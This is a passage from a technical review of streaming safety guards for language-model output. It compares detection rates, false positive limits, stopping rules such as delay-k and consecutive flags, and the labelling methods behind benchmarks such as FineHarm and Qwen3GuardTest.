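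Zibakhsh and colleagues apply the idea to streaming. Their guard, ToRA, is a small add-on that shares most of its computation with the generating model. They compared it with SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe responses, first with each guard's threshold set to flag at most 5% of 1,703 safe responses, then at most 1%. They also applied these thresholds to safe responses from another dataset, BeaverTails.

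| Guard | Unsafe caught, 5% limit | Safe BeaverTails flagged, 5% limit | Unsafe caught, 1% limit | Safe BeaverTails flagged, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 8.6% | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 4.8% | 48.5% | 1.3% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 8.3% | 59.5% | 1.8% |

All three guards lost more than 20 points of detection when the false positive limit fell from 5% to 1%, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. A weakness of the method is that thresholds that are equally strict on one set of safe responses may not be equally strict on another. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA flagged almost twice as many safe responses as SingProbe, so part of SingProbe's lower detection may come from a threshold that is stricter in practice.

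The same paper shows that a full-text score can hide a failure in streaming. One version of ToRA learned only from labels at the end of each text, while another also learned from labels at 128 points within each response. Both had a full-text F1 of about 81.5, but at the 5% limit the first caught 19.9% of the unsafe responses in streaming and the second caught 83.5%.

KT's full-text-trained guard probably failed for the same reason, a lack of practice with unfinished text. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it kept its recall but stopped many safe responses. ToRA's threshold had to be high enough to keep false flags rare, so the failure appeared as missed harm instead. A developer who looked only at recall would therefore overlook the failure in KT.

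Guards with the same false positive rate can differ in how quickly they fire. In a pilot, a version of ToRA whose training labels did not mark the onset caught 85.0% at the 5% false positive limit, slightly more than the final version. However, the pilot version typically fired 25 tokens after the onset, compared with 5 for the final version.

### ResponseGuard's two operating points

The streaming results for ResponseGuard, the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, are hard to judge without this matching. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 reduced the share of harmful answers it interrupted from 95.0% to 94.3%. The paper gives the share of benign answers interrupted at 0.5, which was 28.5%, but not at 0.56, so readers can't tell how much the higher threshold lowered it.

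Elsewhere the paper argues that guards in production should run at a low false positive rate, and tests a rival guard that reasons in words before each verdict. When false positives are limited to 1%, the rival keeps only about a tenth of its recall. The paper doesn't report how much ResponseGuard would catch at this limit, and says the streaming threshold is not set this strictly. The 95.0% therefore shows what ResponseGuard can catch when it is allowed to interrupt more than a quarter of benign answers.

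ResponseGuard's scores are well calibrated on single verdicts: about 80% of answers that score 0.8 are harmful. This calibration doesn't carry over to streaming, because the first-flag rule in effect uses the highest of many scores, and the highest of ten well-calibrated scores will usually be too high.

The paper also doesn't report the guard's false positive rate on the same benign answers once they are complete. If that rate is 25%, streaming adds few false positives and the guard itself needs to be improved. If it is 5%, most of the interruptions come from checking unfinished text, and training on prefixes might remove them.

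### KT's puzzling threshold result

Matching a low false positive rate often means raising the threshold above 0.5, which Lee and colleagues warn against doing carelessly. They report that when they varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 on both test sets, full-text results stayed stable, but streaming F1 and recall fell sharply above 0.5. They conclude that streaming guards are fragile and that developers should test how well a guard performs at other thresholds.

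This result is impossible under the first-flag rule as stated, because streaming recall at any given threshold is at least as high as full-text recall. A higher threshold can lower recall, but it does so in both modes. If a guard catches 97% of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.7 when it reads the full text, the last streaming check reads the same text and catches the same 97%, regardless of the earlier checks.

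The decline may have occurred because the test reused saved scores. Suppose the program ran once at a threshold of 0.5, stopped at the first prefix to reach it, and saved that prefix's score. It might stop a response at 0.6 even though later prefixes would have reached 0.99. Applying a threshold of 0.7 to the saved scores would then count that response as a miss. This would explain why the decline starts at exactly 0.5, and a guard actually running at 0.7 would not have this problem.

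The program might also have left out the full-text check. That fits less well, because streaming recall at 0.5 was higher than full-text recall for every guard on both sets, which would be surprising without that check. The streaming curves might instead count each unsafe prefix as a separate case. Early prefixes contain less evidence and probably get lower scores, so recall over prefixes could drop even if recall over responses did not.

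The paper doesn't contain enough detail to decide between these explanations. Because the guard and Kor Ethical QA are public, an outside researcher could save the score of every prefix and apply each threshold to the complete series. Until someone does, the result is a poor reason to avoid thresholds above 0.5. Whichever explanation is right, a related warning from Lee and colleagues still applies. Because most real traffic is safe, a higher threshold can make a guard look more precise while it misses more of the rare harmful answers.

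### A policy whose verdicts agree exactly

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* describes a guard with no learned score, built for a system run by HEOSSI, a company in Singapore. Its policy has four rules. Each rule is a pair of text patterns and applies only when both occur, in either order. For example, a spoiler rule might look for the words "thief" and "brother".

The guard works at the release boundary, where text passes from the server to the user. It adds each new chunk to the text generated so far and scans the whole text before releasing the chunk. If the text contains a complete pair, the guard releases nothing more. With chunks of one word, a reader of the film review would see "The thief turns out to be her younger" but not "brother". The guard does not stop the first half of the pair from reaching the reader. In the developer's tests, it released up to 73 characters of the shortest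 texts before blocking, and up to 1,096 characters of texts in which the two patterns were further apart.

The guard scans the text so far with the same function that HEOSSI uses on complete answers, applying the same rules in the same order, so its decision at every chunk is identical to that of a full re-scan. It runs this scan before releasing each chunk, so it withholds the chunk that completes the first pair. This assumes that the application sends only what the guard returns and handles the chunks in order.

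The developer tested the four rules with eight chunk sizes, from 1 to 256 characters. In all 32 trials, the guard gave the same label as the scan of the complete text and withheld the right chunk. Eight texts with only one pattern of a pair correctly passed. Another test varied the distance between the patterns and how much earlier text was scanned with each new chunk. Scanning all the text so far found all 128 pairs. Scanning the new chunk and the 512 characters before it found 96, missing pairs that were too far apart, and scanning the new chunk alone found 38.

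A streaming guard can agree with a re-scan of every prefix and still disagree with a single scan of the finished text. For example, a whole-word search for "brother" matches a prefix that ends partway through "brotherhood", so the guard may block a review that a scan of the finished text would release. The match is provisional until the next character shows that the word has ended, and a guard could avoid the error by holding back an unfinished word. If a pattern instead matches a string of letters anywhere, even inside a longer word, the streaming and full-text verdicts must agree, because text can't lose a string it already contains.

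Provisional matches also make it harder to speed up the guard. Re-scanning all the text for each new chunk is slow. A response of 16,384 characters took 830 milliseconds to scan in chunks of eight characters, compared with 13 milliseconds in chunks of 512. A faster guard would store the patterns it had already found. But if one chunk ends in "she joins a brother" and the next is "hood and meets the thief", a guard that had stored "brother" would block text that a full re-scan would release. A faster version would therefore need its own tests to check that its verdicts match those of a full re-scan.

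Exact agreement also doesn't measure how much harm a guard catches. The pattern guard flagged none of 394 responses labelled unsafe in the public dataset AEGIS2.0, and none of 338 safe ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 202 of the unsafe responses and 28 of the safe ones.

A learned guard such as KT's can also re-read the whole prefix at every check, so its decisions match those of a re-scan in the same sense. But later text can lower its score, and its design doesn't prevent it from withdrawing a flag. Lee and colleagues discouraged this by discarding training responses whose labels went from safe to unsafe and back to safe. Their guard still withdrew flags on about 22 responses in KT's set and 128 in Kor Ethical QA.

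## When to stop the output: FineHarm and the rules for early termination

A guard that sometimes withdraws its flags might work better if it waited for more evidence before ending an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (NeurIPS 2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests a simple version of this with a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which classifies every token and stops the output once it has classified k of them as harmful. Training SCM required a label for every token, so the researchers built a dataset called FineHarm.

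### How FineHarm got its token labels

FineHarm began with 43,628 responses, most from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and the rest from a Llama model with its safety training removed. A vote among three moderation systems determined the labels of the Llama responses. A language model then split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or benign. The researchers kept only harmful responses with at least one harmful sentence and benign responses with none.

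FineHarm labels the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) in each harmful sentence as harmful, and function words such as "the" as benign. One answer in the dataset contains the line "Find the victim's email address". Under this rule, "find", "victim", "email" and "address" are harmful.

The sentence labels are broad because the labelling prompt, printed in the June 2025 preprint of *From Judgment to Interference*, instructs the model to mark sentences that are harmful or sensitive. A sentence could therefore be labelled harmful because of its subject alone.

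The filter also made the dataset easier. FineHarm has 12,837 harmful responses and 16,245 benign ones, so 9% of the harmful responses and 45% of the benign ones dropped out. If the filter removed them all, nearly half of the benign responses contained a sentence that the labelling model considered harmful or sensitive. These responses are the most likely to cause false alarms, and they are missing from both the training and test data. A guard's false positive rate is therefore probably lower on FineHarm than in use.

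The researchers compared their labelling method with three others by training the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM on each set of labels. They scored the results by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

| Labelling method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Content words in harmful sentences | 97.9 |
| Every token gets the response's label | 95.4 |
| Words that GPT-4o-mini deletes to make the response benign | 92.8 |
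| Tokens whose likelihood differs sharply between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one | 89.9 |

These scores measure verdicts on whole responses, so they don't show that the method marks the right words. The second method doesn't locate the harm at all and still scores above 95. The researchers inspected the labels by hand and found the other methods unreasonable, but they don't report how often human readers would agree with the labels they chose.

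### Training on two kinds of label

SCM comes in three sizes, built on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. During training it has two scorers. The token scorer estimates how harmful each token is, given the user's prompt and the response so far. The holistic scorer uses the model's internal representation of the last token to score the whole response. Both scorers share the underlying model, so the response labels also influence the token scores.

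The training loss has three parts:

L = αL_tok + (1 − α)L_hol + βL_logic

L_tok and L_hol are ordinary classification losses for the two scorers. L_logic penalises the guard for scoring the response as harmful without scoring any token as harmful. If h is the holistic score and m is the highest token score, L_logic = −log(1 − h + hm). When h is 0.9, the penalty is 0.09 if m is 0.9 and 1.27 if m is 0.2.

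The penalty can only encourage flags, because it vanishes when h is near zero, however high the token scores are. This fits the results, where removing L_logic made the largest SCM miss 7.6% of harmful responses instead of 2.8% and lowered its false positive rate from 2.3% to 0.7%. Without the holistic scorer, it missed 18.6% of harmful responses.

After training, the researchers discard the holistic scorer. Only the token scorer runs alongside the generating model.

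### The delay-k rule and its results

The delay-k rule stops the output at the first token t for which k of the scores c(1) to c(t) have reached the threshold θ, where c(j) is the score of token j. These k tokens don't have to be consecutive. With k = 1, this is the first-flag rule.

As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The paper speaks of false-alarm and missed-alarm rates, which are the FPR and the FNR. Since 44% of FineHarm's responses are harmful, the precision and recall figures imply these rates:

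| k | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15% | about 1% |
| 4 (largest SCM) | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 | about 1.5% | about 9% |

Waiting for four tokens removes most of the false alarms and adds few misses. Waiting for six more removes less than one further point of false alarms but adds about six points of misses. The researchers chose k = 4 for all three sizes, with thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7. They suggest a smaller k for children's products and a larger one for customer service.

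They also trained ordinary moderators on complete FineHarm responses, then had them judge every prefix under a delay-k rule.

| Guard | Macro F1, full text | Macro F1, streaming | FPR, streaming | FNR, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on full texts | 96.4 | 93.2 | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on full texts | 95.7 | 88.8 | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on full texts | 98.2 | 87.8 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
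| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on full texts | 92.8 | 78.6 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SCM-0.5B | – | 95.6 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| SCM-1.5B | – | 97.9 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| SCM-7B | – | 97.5 | 2.3% | 2.8% |

KT's guard, which was trained on full text, also stopped many safe responses. Since the same failure occurred on FineHarm, which is in English, Korean word order can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison may exaggerate SCM's advantage. The researchers searched for the best stopping rule among thresholds up to 0.9 and values of k up to 10. The best rules for ModernBERT and the two larger Qwen2.5 moderators were at both limits, so stricter rules might have improved their scores. SCM-7B also beats the 7B moderator's full-text score by almost five points, but that moderator scores oddly low, below much smaller ones. The best full-text score, 98.2, is slightly higher than any SCM's.

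The Qwen2.5-0.5B moderator missed 5.5% of harmful responses when it read them whole and 9.4% in streaming. Streaming could not increase misses under the first-flag rule with a fixed threshold, because there it can only add flags. Under delay-k, a high score on the finished text counts as only one flag, which is not enough to stop the output. A parity check for such a rule has to count both verdicts that change from harmful to safe and verdicts that change from safe to harmful.

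### What "18% of tokens" covers

The paper's headline result is a macro F1 above 0.95 after seeing 18% of a response's tokens on average, but that average covers only harmful responses. SCM stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. It has to read a benign response to the end before it can pass it, so the F1 depends on reading far more than 18% of the tokens. SCM would read about 64% of the average response on FineHarm's mix, and nearly all of it on ordinary traffic, which is mostly benign.

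Whether 18% is early depends on where the harm begins. Across FineHarm's harmful responses taken together, harmful words are spread roughly evenly from start to end and make up about a third of the text. These responses average 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. If harmful words were evenly spread within each response too, the fourth harmful word would arrive after about 12 words, or 3% of the way through, and a trigger at 18% would be rather late. But some responses may open with a long harmless passage, in which case 18% could be too early. FineHarm's token labels make it possible to measure detection delay, but the paper scores only whole responses.

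Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, measured SCM's timing on other data. Annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses, and both SCM-7B and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to fire before it. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on keywords. They were presenting a rival guard, and their result may not hold for subtler harm because they chose responses whose harmful passages were easy to locate. The early firing is consistent with FineHarm's broad sentence labels, since a guard trained to treat sensitive sentences as harmful may fire before any explicit harm appears. *From Judgment to Interference* itself describes SCM reacting to the word "However" in an answer that condemns poaching and then offers a guide to it.

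SCM is also much less accurate outside FineHarm. Its F1 for harmful responses is 97.2 on FineHarm, but Fang and colleagues measured 83.4 on BeaverTails, 80.4 on Aegis 2.0 and 59.8 on SafeRLHF. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored similarly on these sets, so SCM is not unusually weak, and FineHarm is probably an easy test for a guard trained on data from the same source. In the SCM researchers' own tests, SCM-7B missed 57% of the harmful texts in ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and chatbots. It also flagged 25% of the benign texts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements.

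### Other ways of waiting

Many guards act on a single score above their threshold. Fang and colleagues' own guard stops the output at the first such score, as does the guard that Wang and colleagues describe. *PGuard* flags a token if the score for any risk category reaches that category's threshold, and leaves any further action to the application. The first-flag rule adds no delay, but every check is another chance for a false flag. The training method in *Kelp* (2025), a paper on another token-level guard, encourages low scores on the first tokens of every response, which should reduce false flags.

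According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or "controversial", its label for content whose safety depends on context. This prevents a single token from triggering a flag.

Lenin and colleagues combine the two approaches in HaloGuard 2.0. The guard stops the output if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. A single very high score can therefore stop a short harmful answer.

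| Rule | False flags it ignores | Delay after the first flag | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | none | none | answers with no score above the threshold |
| Two in a row (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | isolated single flags | 1 token or more | one-token answers; answers whose flags are never adjacent |
| One at 0.975 or two in a row at 0.70 (HaloGuard 2.0) | isolated scores below 0.975 | none for a score of 0.975, otherwise 1 token or more | one-token answers that score below 0.975 |
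| Four in total (SCM) | up to three flags per response | 3 tokens or more | answers with fewer than four flagged tokens |

A rule that waits before stopping the output can miss a short answer. Suppose the user of the film website asks who the thief is, and the assistant replies "Her brother." Those two words give away the ending. Even if the guard flagged every token, SCM's rule could not stop the reply unless the tokenizer split it into at least four tokens, whereas HaloGuard's rule could stop it with fewer.

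Lenin and colleagues required every candidate rule for their English guard to be able to fire on harmful answers of one to three tokens. They point out that rules based on long runs or averages do well on benchmarks where unsafe answers are long, and that F1 doesn't reveal that these rules miss short ones, because most test sets contain few of them. Their multilingual guard doesn't meet the requirement. It fires only after three consecutive tokens score 0.675 or higher, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

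The best rule also depends on the token labels used to train the guard. The Qwen Team located the first unsafe token in each unsafe training response by sampling many continuations and using a language model to confirm the result. They then labelled that token and everything after it unsafe. A guard that follows these labels produces an unbroken run of flags, so waiting for two in a row delays the stop by one token. In FineHarm, function words interrupt the runs. "Find the victim's email address" has four harmful words but never more than two in a row. A rule that waited for four consecutive flags would miss this sentence, so a cumulative count suits these labels better.

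### Why counts grow riskier with length

SCM's cumulative count never resets, so three false flags at the start of a long answer leave it one false flag away from stopping the output, even if hundreds of harmless tokens follow. A rule based on consecutive flags restarts its count after every token that the guard labels safe, so scattered false flags don't accumulate.

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of the tokens in safe answers and its errors are independent. The chance that it stops a safe answer would be:

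| Length of answer | First flag | Four flags in total | Two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 63% | 2% | 1% |
| 500 tokens | 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 99% | 9% |

The count and run rules look about equally safe at 100 tokens but very different at 500. Real errors cluster around alarming phrases, so consecutive false flags are more common than the table suggests. A burst of four false flags would stop the answer under all three rules, but only a run rule protects against scattered false flags.

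FineHarm's benign responses average about 216 words, roughly half the length of its harmful ones, so SCM's false positive rate of about 2% may rise considerably in a product with longer answers. The paper doesn't break the rate down by length. A developer could limit the problem by counting only the flags among the last 50 tokens, for example, so that earlier false flags stop counting.

The guard in *PGuard* can report a score once every few tokens instead of at every token, because harm usually appears across phrases rather than in single tokens. This is meant to save computing time. Checking less often is also another way to reduce false flags, though it adds a short delay.

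### Choosing the rule on separate data

Trying many thresholds and values of k on a test set and reporting the best result overstates the guard's performance. Some combinations will happen to suit the borderline responses in that set and do worse on new ones. The SCM researchers chose k on a validation set, a tenth of FineHarm that they kept apart from the training and test data. This protects against chance fits to the test set, but the chosen k may still work less well on data that differs from FineHarm.

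Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's two thresholds by searching in steps of 0.025 on the same six benchmarks they used for testing, where the guard's average F1 was 83.6. To measure how much luck contributed to that score, they split each benchmark in half at random, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the guard on the other. They repeated this with the halves exchanged and with a second random split. The average F1 on the held-out halves was 83.3.

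The difference is small, as expected when a search sets only two numbers using 12,347 responses, but it changes the ranking. HaloGuard's 83.63 puts it just ahead of two Qwen3Guard models that read complete answers and score 83.57, while the held-out figure puts it behind them.

Choosing a separate rule for every benchmark inflates results more. Lenin and colleagues found that it would add about three points to their average F1, and they rejected it because a guard in use can't know which benchmark a request resembles. The Qwen Team did something similar in their published averages, which use whichever of their guards' two modes scores better on each test set. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. For the largest guard that reads complete texts, choosing the better mode for each test set raises the average F1 on English prompts from 86.2 in strict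 mode to 90.0.

HaloGuard's held-out score is also less independent than it appears. Lenin and colleagues studied an earlier version's errors on the six benchmarks and used them to design 106,043 additional training responses. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of mistakes its earlier version had made on them. Because errors from both halves of the benchmarks informed the training responses, splitting the benchmarks in half tests only the choice of thresholds.

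## Timing measured against human-marked sentences: Qwen3GuardTest

A test of whether a stopping rule fires at the right point needs responses in which someone has marked where the unsafe content begins. The Qwen Team built such a set for Qwen3Guard-Stream and released it in Qwen3GuardTest, a public test collection. Other developers have since used it to compare their guards with Qwen's.

### Why the annotators marked sentences

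People often disagree about which token makes a response unsafe. In "The thief turns out to be her younger brother", one annotator might choose "her", because it narrows down the suspects, and another might choose "brother". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this disagreement as the reason for labeling sentences instead of tokens. Annotators marked the first sentence in which the content became unsafe or controversial. In the film review, both annotators would mark the third sentence.

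*SingProbe Technical Report* adds that harm often comes from a combination of words and their context, so a single token has no stable label. SingProbe's developers inspected FineHarm's token labels by hand and found a lot of noise.

The Qwen Team took its samples from public safety datasets and from its own collection of text written by reasoning models. It discarded samples with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 responses with only a final answer and 569 that also include the reasoning. Discarding them probably made the test easier, because annotators are most likely to disagree about responses that turn unsafe gradually.

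On the 813 plain responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence about 86.0% of the time. The other 14% were early flags, late flags and misses.

For the responses with reasoning, the Qwen Team uses a looser measure and reports that the guard detected unsafe content within 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, in about 66.8% of cases. The report presents this as a latency, which suggests that the count starts at the marked sentence, but "within the first 128 tokens" could also mean from the start of the text. The Qwen Team says reasoning text is harder because it is informal and loosely structured. That is plausible, but the gap between 86.0% and 66.8% doesn't show how much harder it is, because the two figures use different measures.

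### On time, late or missed

Researchers at SB Intuitions, a Japanese company, reused the 813 plain responses in *Predict, Don't React* to test their guard, StreamGuard. They sort each response by where the guard first triggers:

- **On time:** at or before the end of the marked sentence.
- **Late:** after the end of the marked sentence.
- **Missed:** never.

Qwen3GuardTest uses the end of the marked sentence as the deadline because such sentences usually open with neutral words. In the film review, a guard that flags the text only at "brother" is not slow, even though the sentence began several words earlier.

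The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. Every guard had to flag two prefixes in a row. The last column comes from a separate test on safe responses.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard 0.6B, built on Qwen3 | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
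| StreamGuard 3B, built on Llama 3 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B, built on Llama 3 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard was on time for about 22 more responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream and missed about 24 fewer. It was late slightly more often. Of the responses each guard caught, StreamGuard caught 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. StreamGuard's higher on-time rate therefore comes from catching more unsafe responses, and there is no evidence in this test that it catches them sooner.

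### Giving every guard the same text

Guards from different model families split text into different tokens, so the SB Intuitions researchers used Qwen's tokens as a common scale. They converted the first Qwen token of a response back into text, then the first two, and so on, and gave each guard those prefixes. Some tokens end partway through a character, such as an emoji, so the researchers skipped any prefix that didn't form valid text.

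They describe this as slightly conservative for guards from other model families. The likely reason is that a Llama-based guard sometimes receives a prefix that ends in the middle of one of its own tokens, which never happens to Qwen's guard. In a product, Qwen's guard can be the one at a disadvantage. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, the guard takes Qwen3 token IDs as input, so a developer who uses it with a Llama model has to convert the text first. KT's method of cutting every 100 characters favours neither family, but it is too coarse to show where in a sentence a guard fired.

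### F1 without safe responses

*Predict, Don't React* also reports F1 on this set, 97.5 for StreamGuard 8B and 95.9 for Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B. All 813 responses are unsafe, so no flag can be a false positive and precision is always 1. If R is recall, the formula for F1 reduces to

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

StreamGuard's recall of 95.1% gives an F1 of 97.5, and Qwen's 92.1% gives 95.9. These F1 scores therefore add no information beyond the share of missed responses, and they make the guards look more alike because, near full recall, one point of recall changes F1 by only about half a point. A guard that missed half of the unsafe responses would still score 67, and one that flagged every response would score 100.

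### How little waiting the set requires

The marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses, according to a footnote in *Predict, Don't React*. A guard can't fire too early on these responses, because no text comes before the marked sentence. Only about 73 responses open with safe text and can be used to test whether a guard waits for the harm to appear.

Even in those 73, a trigger during the safe opening counts as on time. If the film review were in the set, a guard that fired at "retired detective" would get the same credit as one that fired at "brother". A guard that flagged every token would fire at the second token of every response and score 100% on time.

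The Qwen Team's own measure is stricter because it counts only flags inside the marked sentence. But the guard that flags every token would still score about 91%, higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 86.0%, because its trigger would almost always fall in the first sentence.

The two measures together give a rough estimate of how often Qwen's guard fires early, before the marked sentence. An on-time trigger falls either inside that sentence or before it. The guard's on-time rate is between 88.3% and 91.0%, depending on its size, and 86.0% of its first flags fall inside the sentence. That leaves about 2 to 5%, or roughly 19 to 41 responses, flagged before it. The guard would then have fired early on between a quarter and just over half of the 73 responses where it could. The estimate combines two teams' runs, which may have differed in model size or settings, but it fits the early firing that Fang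 and colleagues observed on their own 300 responses.

SingProbe describes the same weakness in safety datasets generally. Most unsafe responses in them turn harmful near the start, so a guard can look accurate by reacting to the user's question or to an alarming early word. A better test would include safe responses that begin the same way as unsafe ones, like the matched pairs that Lenin and colleagues use.

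### What the false-positive test adds

The SB Intuitions researchers ran each guard on the safe answers in XSTest-Response, which share many words with unsafe ones, to check that StreamGuard wasn't simply flagging more. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of these answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 4.6%, which is about 17 of about 368 for each guard.

This rules out a guard that flags everything. It also makes the 8B comparison fairly convincing, since StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe responses at practically the same false positive rate. The two 0.6B guards are even more closely matched, because both are built on Qwen3 models of the same size. Their false positive rates differ by 0.1 points, and StreamGuard missed about half as many unsafe responses. The result for the middle sizes is less clear. StreamGuard 3B missed fewer unsafe responses than Qwen's 4B guard, but it stopped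 6.0% of safe answers while Qwen's stopped 4.9%, so it may just flag more readily.

The extra test is of little use for judging timing, however. It measures how often a guard stops an answer that is safe throughout, but the 813 responses fail to penalise early flags in answers that later turn unsafe. A guard could pass both tests and still flag the opening of most answers to harmful questions.

The on-time rate can mislead when used alone, as the researchers' own experiments with StreamGuard show. StreamGuard's training target is normally the average harm score of several possible continuations of each prefix. When the researchers used the highest score instead, the on-time rate rose from 92.6% to 95.1% and misses fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. But the guard then stopped 6.8% of the safe XSTest answers, and its average F1 on six ordinary response benchmarks fell from 81.9 to 79.0. The researchers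 kept the average, though a developer who looked only at the 813 responses would have chosen the highest score.

### The same responses at a fixed false positive rate

Zibakhsh and colleagues used the same 813 responses for their comparison at false positive limits of 5% and 1%. They measured detection, the share of first flags inside the marked sentence, and the median delay from the onset.

| Guard | In marked sentence, 5% limit | Median delay, 5% limit | In marked sentence, 1% limit | Median delay, 1% limit |
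|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 77.1% | 7 tokens | 43.3% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 61.5% | 7 tokens | 37.0% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 75.6% | 5 tokens | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens |

The stricter limit also made every guard slower to detect unsafe responses. At the 1% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected slightly more unsafe responses than ToRA, but more of ToRA's flags fell in the marked sentence. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the stopping rules may explain part of this difference, because Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flags in a row and ToRA needs one. ToRA was also trained on Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels for where unsafe content begins, so the two guards are not independent.

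These results give context for the on-time rates in *Predict, Don't React*. With its default settings, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B caught 90.4% of the 813 responses. At the 5% limit it caught 84.7%, which implies that the default settings flag more than 5% of Zibakhsh and colleagues' safe responses. At the 1% limit, 43.3% of its first flags fell in the marked sentence, and at most another 9% could have come earlier. Its on-time rate would then be no more than about 52%, compared with 88.3% at the default settings.

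### Two definitions of an unsafe prefix

Whether an early trigger is a mistake depends on what the guard is supposed to decide. Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to recognise prefixes that are *already unsafe*, while StreamGuard learns to recognise those *likely to become unsafe*. Both teams created training labels by having language models continue a prefix in several ways, but they used the continuations differently.

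The Qwen Team's label depends on two conditions. Let P be the prefix, R₁ to Rₖ its sampled continuations, G the verdict of a Qwen3Guard model on a completed response, and J the verdict of a second model that judges the prefix alone. Then P is unsafe if

(number of continuations for which G(P + Rⱼ) is unsafe or controversial) / k ≥ 0.85

and J(P) = unsafe.

The first prefix to meet both conditions marks the onset. The Qwen Team chose 85% because that value agreed well with human labels in a pilot. The team added the second condition because language models may continue a harmless prefix in a harmful way, which would make the prefix look more dangerous than it is. They instructed the second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, not to guess what comes next.

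StreamGuard's label is a number between 0 and 1. If O is the harm score of a completed response and there are M continuations, the label is

v(P) = [O(P + R₁) + … + O(P + Rₘ)] / M

where the sum runs over all M continuations. This estimates the expected harm of carrying on from P. The main version uses 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. For a complete response, the label is simply whether the response is unsafe.

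Suppose a prefix of the film review ends in "The thief turns out to be". Of 16 continuations, 14 name the thief and the other two say something harmless, such as "very hard to guess early". If the harm score is 1 for a spoiler and 0 otherwise, v(P) is 0.875, so a trigger here is right under StreamGuard's definition. The prefix also meets Qwen's first condition, since 87.5% of the completed responses are unsafe. It fails the second because nothing in the text so far gives the ending away, so the trigger is premature under Qwen's definition.

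Disagreements should nearly always run in this direction. With the same continuations and a harm score of 0 or 1, any prefix that meets Qwen's two conditions has a v(P) of at least 0.85. StreamGuard's definition therefore supports every trigger that Qwen's does, plus some earlier ones. A guard that learned StreamGuard's definition well should trigger sooner, but the 813 responses can hardly show this. Most of them have no sentence before the marked one, and a trigger anywhere up to the end of the marked sentence gets full credit.

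### The case for each definition

A person can check whether a prefix is already unsafe by reading it. The verdict doesn't depend on which model is writing the response, and the developer can point to the offending words when a user asks why a response stopped. Judging only the text so far also keeps the guard from stopping responses that come close to a dangerous subject and then move away from it. But the guard can flag harmful words only after the model has generated them, and by then the user may have read them.

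Forecasting can prevent that. In *Predict, Don't React*, the example "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet but will probably lead to some. The SB Intuitions researchers also argue that their labels are easier to reuse, because a forecast belongs to a piece of text, whereas Qwen's labels point to a particular token in Qwen's tokenizer. They used targets created for Llama to train guards built on Google's Gemma 3, and the one-billion-parameter version missed only 3.5% of the 813 responses.

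A guard can forecast correctly and still stop a harmless answer. If v(P) is 0.875, one in eight continuations is safe on average, and a guard that fires at P stops those too. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would probably accept it to block bomb-making instructions, but not to block film spoilers.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. A prefix looks safer when the model refuses to continue it than when the model readily writes harmful text. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of the responses when all its continuations came from Llama 3 8B and 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B. This gap of about eight points is three times the gap between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8B. A guard trained on continuations from a model that readily writes harmful text may overestimate the risk of harm in a product whose model rarely does so.

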